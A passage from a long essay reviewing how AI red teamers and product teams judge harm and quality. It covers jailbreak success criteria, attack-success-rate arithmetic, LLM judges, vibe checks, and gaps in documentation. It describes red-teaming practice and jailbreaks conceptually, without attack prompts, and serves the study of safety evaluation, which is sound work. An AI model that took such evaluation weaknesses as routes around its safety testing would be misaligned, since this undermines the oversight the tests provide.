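People disagree more about false instructions. A model asked how to build a bomb may confidently give steps that would never work. One participant said that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem" for this reason (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training). The argument for counting such an answer as harmful is that the model complied, and a later or better-informed model that did the same would be dangerous, while the argument against is that nobody can build anything with it. Which argument is stronger depends on the purpose of the test. If a developer wants to know whether its refusal training works, the false answer is a failure.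 If it wants to know whether the model would help a weapon-maker, as in the capability tests that safety frameworks require, only accurate help matters.

Some cases raise questions of law or language that red teamers can't settle by being more careful. Two participants couldn't decide whether a model that printed the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song had violated copyright, so they couldn't tell whether the attack had succeeded. Another struggled with prompts about smoking cannabis because the law in his home country differed from the law where he did his research.

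One participant asked a model in both English and Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. In English, the model warned that he would inevitably ruin his vision and added sarcastically that going blind now would spare him trouble later. In Chinese, it dismissed the worry and encouraged him to keep using the phone. A tester who looks mainly for abuse would flag the English answer, while one who looks for bad medical advice might flag both. A tester who reads only one of the languages would not see that the answers differ.

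The harm an answer does also depends on who receives it. Some of Inie and colleagues' interviewees doubted that offensive language was among the worst harms. One didn't think it mattered if a chatbot was rude to the only person who could see it, particularly if that person had tricked it into being rude, but thought it was bad when people got a social media bot to insult others. The researchers add that someone who spends twenty turns goading a model into abuse is unlikely to be shocked by the result. A model that reveals private information after twenty turns is still dangerous, however, because nobody can predict when it will happen again.

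Microsoft's red team reached a similar view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes more than 80 operations on over 100 products, up to October 2024. The team distinguishes a user who deliberately breaks a system's safeguards from one who stumbles on harmful content, and thinks the accident is probably worse even if the text is identical. They say most safety research assumes a deliberate attacker. An attack success rate covers only the deliberate case, because every prompt in the test is an attack.

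They also advise starting from the possible damage and working backwards to the attack. The same language model might help one customer write fiction and another summarise patients' medical records, and an error that hardly matters in the first product could hurt someone in the second. Judging the model's output alone doesn't account for how it is used.

Sometimes no single output is harmful, but many outputs together show a bias. The team tested an image generator with prompts that mentioned a secretary and a boss without giving their genders. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people's genders by hand. One picture of a male boss and a female secretary is unremarkable, so the tester can see the bias only by counting across many pictures.

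### How one test gives three success rates

In a hypothetical example, a team sends a model 100 attack prompts that ask for dangerous chemical instructions. The model refuses 60. In 20 cases it gives detailed instructions that are wrong, in 10 it refuses and then answers accurately, and in 10 it answers accurately at once.

| Rule for a successful attack | Answers that count | Attack success rate |
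|---|---|---|
| The model gives any instructions | 20 wrong + 10 after a refusal + 10 at once | 40% |
| The model gives accurate instructions | 10 after a refusal + 10 at once | 20% |
| The model gives accurate instructions without refusing first | 10 at once | 10% |

Each rule has some rationale. The 40% figure measures how often the safety training fails to prevent an attempt at an answer. The 20% figure measures how often an attacker gets something usable, but only if someone on the team knows enough chemistry to judge the answers. The 10% figure is the hardest to defend because an attacker will read past a polite refusal, but a tired reviewer who judges each answer by its first line could easily arrive at it.

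The choice of rule can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose a second model refuses 75 of the same prompts and gives accurate instructions for the other 25, 5 times after first refusing and 20 times at once. The second model has the lower attack success rate under the first rule (25% against 40%), but the first model has the lower rate under the other two (20% against 25%, and 10% against 20%). A developer could truthfully publish either comparison. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent ways of judging harm make it difficult to compare published results for attacks, models and defences.

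### Handing the decision to a program

Red teamers often have far more answers than they can read. One participant in the dataset study helped run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats. Reading them at a minute each would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. Another participant said that human evaluators were very hard to recruit, even for just the last step of a project.

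The simplest substitute is keyword matching, in which a program looks for particular words. One participant used it to check for harmful words, though he thought it "not a very effective evaluator" and expected many errors in both directions. In the invented example, a program that looked for dangerous words could report a success rate above 40%, because a refusal often repeats the dangerous word ("I can't help you make chlorine gas"). A program that looked for refusal phrases, and counted every answer without one as a success, would report 30%, made up of the 20 wrong answers and the 10 accurate answers given immediately. It would miss the 10 accurate answers that came after a refusal, which are among the most dangerous in the set.

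An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, can at least assess the whole answer. One participant read outputs himself, looked for patterns, and used what he found to write judging instructions for a stronger model. Another combined keyword matching, a published LLM-based method called StrongREJECT, and his own evaluator, hoping the three methods would make up for one another's mistakes.

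Someone still has to write the rules the judge applies. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reproduces the rules that come with HarmBench. An answer counts only if it is an unambiguous example of the harmful behaviour, and "vague or very short instances do not count". Merely discussing the behaviour doesn't count, and for programming tasks the answer must include code. These rules settle some hard cases, but they don't mention accuracy. A judge that follows them literally would probably count detailed but wrong instructions and exclude vague ones.

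*Jagged Judges* (2026) gives LLM judges a different policy for rating the red-team conversations that Anthropic published. An answer is unsafe if the assistant goes along with the harmful request, plays along with a harmful scenario, or fails to push back on a clearly dangerous request after the conversation has escalated. An assistant that responds to a violent fantasy with mild sympathy and no useful detail could fail this test and pass HarmBench's. The crowdworkers who took part in these conversations in 2022 had no written definition of harm, so the judges are applying a standard that was written later.

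With automation, the red teamer therefore decides in advance which judge to use, what rule to give it and what score counts as harm, and the program applies those decisions to every answer. Feffer and colleagues, for example, set the threshold for harm at 6 out of 10. People outside the team, such as whoever trained the judge model, make other parts of the judgment.

Having a program judge answers against a written rule has advantages over relying on crowdworkers. People can read and criticize the rule, which they can't do with a crowdworker's private sense of harm, and the program doesn't get tired after hundreds of answers. But a badly worded rule produces the same mistake thousands of times, far more than a person who misreads a single answer. If the attack success rate is low, the team has little reason to look for the mistake.

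LLM judges aren't perfectly consistent either. The participant who combined three evaluators found that StrongREJECT could give the same prompt different scores at different times. He thought misclassifications were rare, but argued that an inconsistent evaluator can't be trusted even if it is accurate. That seems too strong, because a team could run the judge several times and average the scores. Averaging won't correct a judge that is consistently wrong, though, and another participant worried more about that. This participant thought the field had given judges too little scrutiny and wanted researchers to test each judge on the task at hand before relying on it. Access to models can also be an obstacle outside industry. One lab lost its access to OpenAI's models because its red-teaming research, which involved generating harmful content, had broken the terms of use.

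### Who checks the answers

Most participants trusted people more than programs, but only eight of the 22 reported using human evaluators. Some of the eight used students or colleagues, and one hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to find out whether his classifier's decisions were believable. He worried that anonymous workers might rush to earn money. Most of the eight had no particular criteria for choosing evaluators and saw no drawback in the people they chose.

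The 2022 kappa scores are one reason to doubt that any educated reader can judge harm. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives another. In the PluriHarms dataset, prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording received harm scores up to 100 points apart. Differences that large may be extreme cases, but they suggest that some raters were reacting to how a request sounded. The paper argues that people without the relevant knowledge may have no real opinion on, for example, how dangerous a technical answer about nuclear reactors is, and so make one up when a researcher asks.

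Ganguli and colleagues had already run into this problem. Some of their crowdworkers asked for bomb or methamphetamine instructions, and the researchers weren't sure the workers could tell whether the answers were any good. They suggested bringing in outside organisations with specialist knowledge. Four years later, a participant in the dataset study made much the same point, saying he thought only professionals could judge the accuracy of an answer about poison gas. Yet none of the study's 22 participants had worked with an expert from outside computer science specifically on red teaming. In the invented example, a team without such experts could calculate the 40% reliably but would have to guess at the 20%.

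Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that LLM judges work well on simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech or sexually explicit content, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science. In several operations, their red team asked specialists to assess content that neither the team nor a language model could evaluate. They write that testers can usually reproduce ordinary security flaws, explain them and rate their severity. When a prompt draws a harmful answer, however, the team may not know how often it will do so again, why it worked, or whether everyone would call the answer harmful. They think the possibility of disagreement about harm calls for a detailed written policy.

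For some harms, the team had no such policy yet. It tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, including a user who has lost a loved one and a user who talks about self-harm. A red teamer might judge an answer partly by whether it makes her uncomfortable, which Bullwinkel and colleagues list among the questions that need human emotional intelligence. The team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines, with examples to help testers distinguish acceptable answers from risky ones. This account comes from the team itself and doesn't report how often testers and experts disagreed, or what happened when they did.

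## What part does intuition play in deciding that a system is good enough?

People who build products on language models have to decide whether a whole system, including its prompts, its interface and the documents it searches, works well enough for its users. This is a broader question than whether one answer is harmful. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 such practitioners in early 2025. They were judging product quality, of which safety is only a part, but they were unusually frank about how they reached a verdict from many outputs, and much of that process was intuition.

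### What people do in a vibe check

Twelve of the 19 participants described starting with a vibe check. One, who built a search product for companies, called these checks "irreplaceable", and another thought a designer's own impressions were the most important evaluation. Others spoke of a "gut feeling". Only three of the 19 gave a reasonably clear account of what they did, as one would expect from Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge.

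In one of the clearer accounts, a data scientist who worked on marketing software deliberately showed his team a flawed prototype so that they would see its errors and start thinking about safeguards. In another, a researcher at an educational platform wanted to find out what his own standards were. Whenever he liked or disliked an output, he tried to work out why.

Whether a system seems good enough also depends on who checks it. One participant, who worked on voice assistants for cars, had people think aloud while they used the system. Sometimes the assistant did something only loosely related to the request. The technical staff called this a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done what he wanted. A team building a training chatbot gave it to a young Black woman, who found it patronising, although nobody on the team had.

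### How impressions turn into scores

A vibe check often determines what a later scored test will measure. One data scientist, who made tools for law enforcement, began by prompting a model by hand to get a feel for how it might produce useful answers. He then generated many more answers with different models, prompts and settings, and collected them in a spreadsheet for users to rate. He based what to look for on his first impressions, so the comparison could easily omit a type of error that he didn't notice at the start.

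The researcher at the educational platform turned his reactions into a list of quality markers, which he gave to a language model as grading criteria. He found the model's examples of strong and weak passages more useful than its numerical scores, and he made the final decision himself.

A designer who worked on a creative-writing assistant went furthest towards a formal test. She ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters, read the lines aloud, and asked herself whether they sounded like a real person and like the character she had in mind. She marked each one out of ten in a "gigantic spreadsheet" to see which prompt did best. Yet she told the interviewer that "it's based on vibes". She was right, because the marks recorded her own reactions, and a colleague might have given different ones. The structure still helped, because it made her judge each prompt on several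 characters rather than on one brilliant line.

Other teams used vibe checks instead of scored tests. A software engineer working on an internal assistant said his team had struggled to find a good method and "ended up with just some sort of vibe, feeling". Several participants used public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but none reported running a comprehensive set of benchmarks on a product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his purposes. Only three participants used LLM judges.

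Earlier studies found much the same. Zhou and colleagues surveyed mostly academic respondents before the language-model boom, and 71% trusted manual inspection over automated measures, according to van der Maden and colleagues' summary. Nahar and colleagues found that only about a third of teams at Microsoft had proper ways of evaluating their language-model features.

When teams did use a number, they sometimes chose it because other people would accept it. A data scientist working on content moderation picked the F1 score so that she could present one figure, even to colleagues who didn't know what an F1 score was. At another company, a workshop showed that product managers and designers meant something different by quality than AI engineers did. They compromised on "groundedness", which is whether the documents a customer supplied support the system's answer. The participant who ran the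 workshop said they chose it because it was the measure her colleagues "were rejecting the least".

### When a result doesn't show what to fix

Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap and consider it the main new finding of their study.

Impressions are hard to act on partly because they describe the whole system. The team whose chatbot came across as patronising believed the user and wanted to fix the problem, but her comment didn't show whether the cause was the wording of the prompt, the personality they had given the chatbot, the length of its answers or the order of the conversation.

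Numerical scores have the same weakness. A designer working on services for local government said that a score of 4.6 out of ten was very hard to act on if nobody knew what had caused it. A language-model product may combine a prompt, a model, its settings, and a program that finds relevant documents. A team trying three options for each of six components would have 729 combinations to compare (3⁶).

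Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time and record the effect. In this example, that would reduce the work to 13 versions, the original plus two alternatives for each component. This is sensible, but it works best when each component affects the result separately. The researchers report that the components interact unpredictably, so this method could miss a fault that appears only when two components change together.

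Some teams hadn't decided what a bad score would mean. The participant whose colleagues had chosen groundedness asked them what they would do if the system scored 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would "monitor for trends", and when she asked whether they would withdraw the product, nobody replied. She suspected they might ignore a score they didn't like. Formal procedure is meant to prevent this by setting a threshold, and sometimes the response to crossing it, before the test.

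Van der Maden and colleagues conclude that vibe checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and there is often no single correct answer. They disagree with earlier researchers who treated manual judgment as a stopgap until better measures arrive. The interviews partly support their conclusion, since people in very different companies kept returning to their own impressions after finding that scores didn't help. But the study didn't compare these impressions with how the products later performed, so it can't show how often the vibe checks were right. The researchers acknowledge that their emphasis on social and organisational matters shaped their interpretation.

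### Personal prompts and personal criteria

People outside product teams also judge models this way. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied this habit, which they call vibe-testing, among mostly technical users. They surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media and collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. The researchers used language models to extract the passages in which a reviewer tried a particular task and judged the result, then corrected the extracts by hand. They note in a footnote that they chose those language models by vibe-testing.

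Most survey respondents (82%) had vibe-tested a model. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. Respondents judged answers by correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with their workflow (41%).

In a survey about vibe-testing, about 86% of respondents had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked what benchmarks miss, they most often chose fit with their own workflow and style, and they also chose the handling of vague requests, stability when the same prompt is repeated, clarity, and trust. People who volunteer for such a survey probably vibe-test more than most people. The 86% figure also doesn't show that the benchmarks were wrong, because a model can seem better than its scores suggest just by writing fluently.

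Itzhak and colleagues describe vibe-testing as personal both in the prompts people choose and in the criteria they use to judge the answers. In one of their examples, a reviewer wanted a concept explained through cooking to someone without technical knowledge, then praised an answer for being clear and familiar. Someone else could run the same prompt and prefer the other model's answer because it was more thorough. So two careful testers can disagree about which model is better without either having made a mistake.

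The researchers then automated the process. A language model turned a short description of a user into a profile of what that person would ask and value, and another step rewrote standard coding problems to suit the profile. Two models attempted each problem, and LLM judges chose the better answer from that user's point of view. If only one model's code worked, it won, so the user's taste mattered only when both succeeded or both failed.

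The table shows how often GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. The four users are fictional.

| User | Standard wording | Reworded, nothing personal added | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

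With standard wording, the LLM judges almost always picked the small model as the one a beginner would prefer. Itzhak and colleagues examined the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while the small model explained things at length like a tutor. Once the prompt showed that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 won about three-quarters of the comparisons. Neutral rewording barely changed the results, so the personal content probably made the difference. The effect did not appear between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, where the larger one won 54% of the time for the beginner with either kind of prompt.

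This experiment has limitations. GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts, and the judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model, so both models compared in the table were also judges. The trends were mostly similar when a Qwen model rewrote the prompts. Six graduate students judged a sample of 32 comparisons from the wider experiment. They agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the standard prompts but less often on the eight personalised ones, and the researchers call the personalised result inconclusive. Nobody has yet confirmed with human judges that personalisation reverses the preference.

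The automated version also left out safety and stability. The researchers list both among the things vibe-testers look at, but thought them less relevant to single coding questions. A developer who used this program to judge a model's safety would therefore measure less than an attentive person would notice when testing by hand.

### How a company came to trust its numbers

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) is one of the best first-hand accounts of how teams decide whether to believe a result, though it predates the chatbot era. It describes six months in 2017 at a large American e-commerce and media company, called DeepNetwork in the paper, where Passi worked as a data scientist. The researchers gathered more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. The teams were predicting customer behavior rather than judging whether a system was safe, so the study is useful mainly for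 showing how people handled doubtful results.

In one project, data scientists built two models to predict which customers would cancel a paid service. The better one was about 30% accurate, meaning that about 30% of the customers it flagged did cancel. The director of data science was disappointed. The score never improved, but his team's disappointment faded. They argued that cancellations are extremely hard to predict and that some correct predictions were better than none. They also replaced the yes-or-no labels with a list of customers ranked by risk, which the director said would "deemphasize the 30%".

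Some of this was reasonable, even though it sounds like making excuses. If 5% of all customers cancel and 30% of flagged customers do, staff who call flagged customers will find six times as many people about to leave as they would by calling at random. The company's technology chief cared most about not missing anyone. He said it would be "gold" if the 2,700 customers his staff contacted each month included all 500 who were likely to leave. That is a hit rate of about 19%, well below the 30% that had disappointed the director. The data scientists, however, were trying to avoid flagging loyal customers. The score couldn't show whether 30% was good enough, because that depended on which mistake mattered more.

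More worryingly, people mostly did this kind of thinking about numbers they disliked. Passi and Jackson saw several cases in which staff broke a disappointing score into its parts, while staff often took an adequate score at face value. A safety team with the same habit would look for flaws in tests its model failed and accept passes without question. Even if each investigation were honest, the overall record would make the model look safer than it was.

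Intuition played a part when the data scientists presented their results to two business analysts, who called them useful within minutes. Nobody at the meeting inspected any customer accounts, and performance scores came up once in an hour. A list of the factors the models weighted most heavily persuaded the analysts. The director asked whether the results matched their "gut feeling", and one analyst replied, "Definitely! These are things we already focus on."

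The other analyst then asked why a factor he considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager answered that the business might already be handling that factor so well that it no longer predicted cancellations. That could have been true, but the team was now treating agreement with the analysts' intuition as evidence for the models and explaining away disagreement, so it's hard to see what list would have counted against the models. The meeting ended with a plan to test the results on real customers, which could have shown that both the models and the analysts were wrong.

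A model could also agree too closely with people's intuition. In another project, business staff rejected a model whose results matched everything they already knew, because it gave them "no new information".

In a project on car loans for people with poor credit, experience served the company better. A data scientist noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He assumed nobody with that income would need such a loan, so he suspected errors in the data and wanted to correct them. Two senior colleagues stopped him and explained that people on good salaries can have debts or a past bankruptcy. His suspicion was also an intuition, and if he had acted on it alone, he would probably have removed or altered real customers' records.

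The same data scientist later had to predict whether applicants' credit scores were above 500. His data gave ranges instead of exact scores, and many people were in the 476–525 range. After trying several other approaches, he deleted everyone in that range and reached 76% accuracy. He admitted that this was imperfect. The figure was also a poor estimate of how the model would perform in use, because the company had credit data for only about a tenth of its applicants and so couldn't exclude borderline applicants in advance.

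The business team didn't like the number and refused even a trial, complaining that nobody had explained how the model reached its results. One manager said the presentation had amounted to "do you like these numbers?" The team was probably right to hesitate, although their stated reason had nothing to do with the deleted applicants. People at DeepNetwork also sometimes trusted a result because of who had produced it, and data scientists trusted data from business analysts more than data from data engineers.

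### Where a standard of quality comes from

Someone's intuition may already be part of the standard before there is anything to score. For the ethnography *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (AI and Ethics, 2024), Wu followed a small AI laboratory in Belgrade from October to December 2023. The laboratory, which belongs to a non-profit foundation that trains diplomats, was building a system to summarise recordings of international conferences. Wu calls the method an "AI lab study", after an older tradition in which sociologists watch scientists at work.

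To build the system, the staff had to decide what a good summary was, so they asked people they knew. A linguist taught them to see a discussion as questions and answers. A debater added that an answer consists of key points and supporting facts. The foundation's lead reporter, who had covered one of the main conferences for years, cared only about the new things speakers said. Wu also drew flowcharts of a typical panel discussion, based on experience of a handful of events, and wrote a script specifying what the model should extract.

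Wu says it doesn't matter whether these ideas were accurate or widely shared, because the aim is to show how personal they were, but it does matter to anyone deciding whether the system is good enough. A diplomat new to internet policy might need the familiar arguments that the reporter wanted to skip, and a summary that included them would score lower on a test written to the reporter's taste.

Wu also watched a manager worry about a chatbot that answered questions about United Nations speeches by finding passages close in meaning to the user's question. The manager kept returning to the example of a speech mentioning that Donald Trump wants a border wall. A reader can't tell whether this was American policy without knowing whether Trump was president at the time. The passage alone may not show that, so the chatbot could answer wrongly. The laboratory already had a button that displayed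 the passages behind each answer, and in December it began experiments to help the search account for context.

The manager always described this as a performance problem, never an ethical one. Wu argues from such cases that every design decision is both technical and ethical, which goes too far, since some technical choices make no difference to anybody. But the example shows a risk for researchers who study safety judgments. If an interviewer had asked the manager about "safety" or "ethics", he might not have mentioned the problem.

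Bennett (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity*, interviewed 23 AI practitioners and observed one at work in an industry laboratory. These practitioners also used intuition, along with rules of thumb and creative problem-solving, to cope with uncertainty in their materials and methods. Bennett objects to governance that assumes predictable steps and easily described outputs, and wants ambiguity to be treated as a basic part of AI work instead of a failure. This fits what van der Maden and colleagues heard from product teams. Some uncertainty is avoidable, though. For example, the Belgrade laboratory could have asked more users what they wanted from a summary, and the DeepNetwork analysts could have looked at some customer accounts.

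### Can anyone check an intuition?

Intuition can find problems that nobody has thought to test for, and in these accounts tests often began with somebody's unease. The Belgrade manager knew enough about diplomacy to imagine that his chatbot might confuse a politician's opinion with a country's policy, a risk he would not have learned of from any benchmark. The woman who found the training chatbot patronising noticed something that its makers had no measure for, and the senior staff at DeepNetwork knew something about borrowers that wasn't in the data. Microsoft's red team similarly argues for using human emotional intelligence to judge how chatbots treat people in distress.

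Intuition is much weaker on rare failures. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts on a system that gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 100. If her prompts are typical of what users ask, she has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no dangerous answers. If the failure happens once in 1,000 prompts, that chance rises to about 95%, yet a chatbot that handles 200,000 queries would give about 200 dangerous answers. A skilled tester improves her odds by targeting likely weaknesses, but then the result depends on how well she guesses where they are.

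Colleagues also can't argue with a standard that nobody has stated. At DeepNetwork, the analysts were at least open about their gut feeling, so another person in the room could have challenged it.

People have an incentive to present their intuitions as numbers. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 technologists, including researchers, developers and activists, and found that some AI ethics work had gained legitimacy by drawing on the authority of automation and numbers. A worried employee may therefore be taken more seriously if she gives a score out of ten, even if the score is based only on her feeling. The designer with the spreadsheet told an interviewer where her marks came from, but a manager who received only the totals might never ask.

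Researchers can check some intuitions by having several people make the same judgment separately. In Itzhak and colleagues' vibe-testing study, the graduate students knew which kind of user to imagine and which qualities to compare. On the standard prompts they agreed with one another 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. Anthropic's attackers and reviewers in 2022, who had no definition of harm, agreed much less. The comparison is loose, because the vibe-testing researchers chose examples that were easy to judge and on which at least two LLM judges already agreed. Still, it suggests that people's impressions can converge when they are given criteria.

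The designer of the writing assistant could easily try this by asking a colleague to mark the same lines without seeing her scores. If their marks differed widely, she would know that her ranking of the prompts was partly a matter of taste, but matching marks would show only that the two of them shared an impression. The makers of the training chatbot also shared an impression of it, and didn't realise it was patronising until an outsider told them.

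## What do practitioners write down, and what do they leave out?

People who weren't there when a team judged a system depend on what the team wrote down. If the designer with the spreadsheet changes jobs, her successor will have her marks but no record of the reactions behind them.

Researchers have proposed many standard forms for keeping better records. A datasheet describes a dataset, including who made it, how, and which uses it suits. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses and test scores. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, collected 37 such proposals and 22 papers with evidence about how the forms work in practice. Eight of those 22 papers also proposed a form.

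### Interviews about documentation

In the summer of 2020, Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people on four teams at one large technology company, twice each, for a total of 23 hours. Between interviews, they asked each person to document a dataset from their recent work by answering all 51 questions from a well-known proposal for datasheets. They published the results in 2022 as *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*.

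Only one of the 11 completed forms the researchers analysed had detailed answers throughout. The person who filled it in spent five or six hours, mostly noting where the information already existed. Others took between half an hour and three hours, and the fastest averaged about 35 seconds per question. Many participants answered just "yes" to questions that also asked for a description. When they didn't know an answer, they often left a blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one person checked an answer with a colleague.

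This was a harsh test because nobody paid the participants or gave them working time for it, and the people who wrote the 51 questions had meant teams to adapt them to their own needs. The exercise shows what people write when nobody requires a record, which several participants said was their normal situation.

Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed a wider range of practitioners: 12 at companies that sell AI platforms, eight at big technology companies and four at consulting firms. All 24 already worked on documentation, so they knew where these efforts stall. But some of them were explaining why their colleagues don't write things down, and those colleagues might give other reasons.

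Documentation problems also came up in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022). Nahar, Zhou and colleagues asked 45 practitioners at 28 organisations how they work together, and documentation was among the main difficulties. One participant complained that the documentation of public datasets is "never sufficient" for the people who build models from them, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022).

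These three studies mostly concern datasets and ordinary machine-learning products from before ChatGPT. They are good evidence of how engineers keep records, but a team that tests for dangerous capabilities may work under stricter rules.

### What survives and what gets lost

Heger and colleagues' participants did keep records, but in scattered places. One team had a wiki with links to its data, descriptions of the columns and the names of people to contact. Another began keeping text files about where its data came from after someone built a model on data that nobody could trace. People also searched old slides, newsletters and emails that their colleagues had written for other purposes.

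Many practitioners thought the code was the best record. "The script should capture everything," one data scientist said. Code records precisely what a team did, but usually not why. Anyone who read the code for DeepNetwork's credit-score model, for example, could have found the line that deleted the borderline applicants, but probably not the data scientist's doubts about deleting them.

Participants also more readily recorded whether they were allowed to use a dataset than whether they should. When asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use the data, five people gave some version of "no", and others listed only what company policy or regulations ruled out. One participant refused to speculate about harm to the people in the data, saying that someone could abuse any dataset.

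Published model cards have similar gaps. Winecoff and Bogen cite a finding that fewer than 30% of public model cards include any evaluation results. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ethical guidelines with ten model cards and earlier counts of what such cards contain. It found that developers write mostly about what a model can do and how reliable it is, and less about fairness, explainability and users' autonomy.

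Automation might make the imbalance worse. Practitioners often ask for tools that fill in records for them, and software can easily log a dataset's size, a score or a version number. Winecoff and Bogen point out that it's much harder to automate recording the reasons for a decision, which readers often need to judge possible harms. If people are slow to update the parts they write by hand, the reasons will go out of date first.

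In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the imbalance for tests of the most advanced models. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, on nine kinds of information. For each kind, a report got 0 if it had nothing, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one.

| Kind of information | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
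| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review of the work and ways to correct it | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions behind the test | 0.56 |
| Testers' access to the model, time and computing power | 0.35 |
| How the developer chose and paid the testers | 0.15 |

The scores for limitations and reasons are misleadingly high, because testers mostly discussed both in general terms without connecting them to particular choices. The low score for assumptions matters more for safety judgments. In the invented case of the biology tests, the whole conclusion depends on the assumption that troubleshooting is what holds novices back. None of the 20 reports stated what would make its results out of date, such as further training of the model. Staufer and colleagues scored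 only how much the testers disclosed, not how well they ran the tests.

None of the nine categories covers disagreement. Neither Heger and colleagues nor Chang and Custis set out to ask about it, or about results that a team had seen and discounted, so the evidence that disagreements and discounted results go unrecorded is indirect. Outsiders tend to hear about them only when a researcher is watching or asking, as with the red teamer who dropped 100 copyright prompts from a standard test.

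### Reasons for leaving things out

The best-supported reason practitioners leave things out is that they have little time for documentation and aren't rewarded for it. "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one of Heger and colleagues' participants said. Chang and Custis heard that documentation didn't count towards performance reviews or promotion, that a startup founder saw it as a luxury, and that some consultants' clients told them not to make it a priority. Winecoff and Bogen report the same pattern and add that people in a hurry sometimes copy text from another system's record. They reviewed earlier studies, though, so this isn't independent confirmation.

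Time also came up among people who evaluate advanced models. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts from companies, non-profits and government bodies. One, who develops evaluations and writes reports on them, said time pressure was one reason reports contain so little about the evaluators, and also mentioned a belief that the technical details are enough to show an evaluation's quality.

Another reason, supported by both documentation studies, is that writers don't know who will read the record. One of Chang and Custis's participants worried that too much detail would produce "a wall of documentation" that nobody would read, while too little would leave out the model's limitations. Heger and colleagues heard that coworkers glance at a wiki page and then book a meeting to ask their questions anyway. Writing the page can then seem pointless until the person who knows the answers leaves.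 Participants in both studies had seen knowledge lost this way, and one had been trying to learn as much as possible from a colleague who was about to retire.

Some facts seem too obvious to practitioners to write down. Many of Heger and colleagues' participants didn't define their team's terms or explain its tools. One wrote notes only "at the level that I know I will know", and another said that the team had never thought of documenting its data for outsiders. Chang and Custis provide weaker evidence on this point. One of their participants asked why anyone should take the time to write down what was already "in my head", but that participant was leading a documentation effort and describing other people's attitude.

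Records also go out of date. Ten of Heger and colleagues' 14 participants chose datasets that grow continuously, although the researchers had asked for ones that rarely change. Some couldn't say how many entries there were or when collection had ended, and one said they wouldn't have much confidence in a datasheet written two years earlier. Chang and Custis heard of a model that changed many times within a few months, and then its owner left the company. The same problem probably affects safety testing, since a developer may still be training a model while testers work on it.

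The evidence is more mixed on whether practitioners fear how others might use the record. Winecoff and Bogen speculate that practitioners might worry about lawsuits or bad publicity if outsiders obtained a list of possible harms. One participant in the study by Heger and colleagues thought that records would make people less afraid. This person didn't want engineers to fear being "hauled up in front of a disciplinary committee" over one mistake, and hoped that datasheets would give them more confidence.

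There is direct testimony that concern for reputation affects what developers publish. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues conducted interviews in September 2025 with ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. They also scored 186 reports that developers released with their models on how much detail each gave about seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. One interviewee at a company said the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad", so they report nothing. Another said developers often run social impact evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person described bias as something "we downplay" in the current political climate.

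Reuel and colleagues also found that some omissions reflect genuine practical difficulties. Interviewees mentioned a shortage of staff and of reliable ways to measure things like privacy or the working conditions of the people who label data. Only about 8% of the 186 reports (roughly 15) covered those working conditions. But environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and developers who had once published these figures presumably still knew how to calculate them. Fear of bad publicity may explain the drop, as may commercial secrecy, because energy figures can help competitors estimate how much computing power a company used.

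Both frank remarks about reputation come from a sample of ten and concern public reports on social impacts. Nobody in these studies said they had left a doubt about a dangerous capability out of an internal file because a lawyer or journalist might read it, so although that may well happen, it's still a guess.

### From a test to a published page

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether its GPT-4o model could change people's opinions. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026), a close reading of developers' safety documents, examines how the result was reported.

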